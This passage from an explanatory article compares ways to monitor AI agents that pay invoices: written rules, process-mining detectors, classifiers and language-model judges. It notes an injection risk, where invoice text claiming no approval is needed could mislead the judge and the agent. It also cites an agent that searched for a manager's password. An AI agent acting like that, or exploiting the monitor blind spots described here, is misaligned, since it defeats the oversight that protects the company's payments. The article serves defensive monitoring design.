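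The published figures imply that about three in five of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule. That doesn't fit *AgentLTL*'s suggestion that the judge was simply stricter, treating the rule as necessary but not sufficient. In that case, every answer the judge accepted would also have passed the rule, and the two would have agreed on 85.5% of runs. The figures don't show whether the judge or the rule was right, so a company that finds a disagreement like this should have a person read some of the disputed runs.

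A judge for invoices is also vulnerable because it reads text from outside the company. A statement in an invoice that the supplier's bills need no approval could mislead the judge as well as the agent. The judge should get the procedure from the company's own files and treat everything in the invoice as evidence.

### Giving alignment results to a trained detector

If a company has written down its procedure, a learned monitor can use it. *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* describes a hybrid that first aligns runs with a Petri net of the procedure and counts the mismatches for each step. An autoencoder or a simpler statistical method then learns which counts are usual in normal runs, and flags runs whose counts it can't reconstruct.

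For invoices, this could distinguish the run with no approval from the run with no log entry, even though both have the same fitness. If normal runs often lack a log entry but never lack an approval, the detector can learn that only the missing approval is unusual.

The table compares F1 for the best version of the hybrid, a threshold on alignment fitness, and the best detector that learned from sequences of steps without using a procedure.

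| Data | Hybrid | Fitness threshold | Detector without a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated processes, 2020 contest | 97.3% | 36.1% | 80.3% |
| Simulated processes, 2021 contest | 87.2% | 33.4% | 78.2% |
| Railway control | 85.2% | 78.8% | 82.6% |
| Covid-19 treatment | 88.5% | 79.1% | 87.2% |

The hybrid won every comparison, but its lead over the fitness threshold is probably exaggerated. The researchers set that threshold at the lowest fitness found in the normal validation data, so one unusually poor normal example could make it very lenient. A version using token replay instead of alignments did better on the railway data (90.5%) but much worse on the Covid-19 data (65.7%), so a company would need to test both.

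The experiment also judged runs in groups of five, so an alarm about five invoices doesn't show which payment to stop. The railway detector described earlier used the same idea on later tests. Its false alarm rate was about 18%, which is a reason not to let such a detector block payments.

The hybrid's alarms are easier to explain than those of an autoencoder that reads raw traces, because its inputs are counts for named steps and software can estimate how much each count contributed. A reviewer would see that mismatches involving approval caused most of the score. *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (2026) combines written and learned knowledge differently, by adding DECLARE rules to an autoencoder, and reports significantly better detection.

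### When normal work changes

The Covid-19 test measured change over time. The researchers counted patients' treatment in the first wave of infections as normal and treatment in the second and third waves as anomalous. Doctors treated patients differently in the later waves, and the detector detected the difference. This is useful for finding out that work has changed, but it doesn't show that anyone did something wrong.

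An invoice monitor would react similarly if the company added a sanctions check to its procedure. With explicit rules, someone edits the procedure and the monitor allows the new step the same day. A model of normal runs would probably flag correct runs until it had learned from enough new ones. A classifier may need new labelled examples, and a judge needs new instructions and another test.

If recent runs contain a breach, a monitor retrained on them can learn to treat it as normal. Deriving a procedure from those runs carries the same risk. Before retraining, someone should check the runs against the mandatory rules and remove any run that breaks one.

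A learned monitor can reject good runs it hasn't seen before, even if the procedure hasn't changed. *DIFF-ERO* (2026) points out that the usual way of training neural networks on business records doesn't explicitly represent parallel steps, so the networks may fail on correct step orders that are missing from the records. The harmless swap could then cause a false alarm again.

### Which monitors should decide

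The four approaches compare roughly like this for an invoice monitor:

| | Written rules and alignments | Model of normal runs | Trained classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations nobody foresaw | Only if they break a rule or don't fit the procedure | Can flag them if they look unusual | Weak on kinds that are rare or missing in training | Can recognise them from context |
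| After an approved change | Edit the procedure | Collect new good runs and retrain | Label new runs and retrain | Edit the instructions and retest |
| Explanation | The exact rule or step | A score | A label, possibly wrong | A reason, possibly wrong |
| Time per run | Usually milliseconds for a short procedure | Tens of milliseconds | One pass through a language model | Half a second to 40 seconds in these tests |

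The written rule should determine the verdict on a payment without approval. It checks a fact in the trace, gives the same result every time, and shows the manager which approval is missing. A learned monitor could only make that verdict less reliable, so it should never be able to clear a run that broke a mandatory rule.

Learned monitors are more useful for choosing which of the other runs a person should read. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a company that pays 1,000 invoices a day would get about 50 false alarms a day. That may be manageable if someone reviews them the next morning, but it would be a nuisance if each one blocked a payment. For very large payments, a short delay may be worth it, and the learned monitor could hold the money until a person has decided whether to pay.

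A cheap model could screen all the runs, and a language model could then read only the flagged ones, as in Anthropic's two-stage check for coding agents. The language model should cite the rule and the tool calls behind its verdict, so that a program can confirm that those calls are in the trace. A person should still read a sample of the runs that the cheap model does not flag.

When a reviewer confirms a new kind of deviation, the company can often turn it into a written rule. After the search for the manager's password, for example, it could forbid the agent from searching for any password. The next attempt would trigger an alarm whether or not the learned monitor flagged it as unusual.
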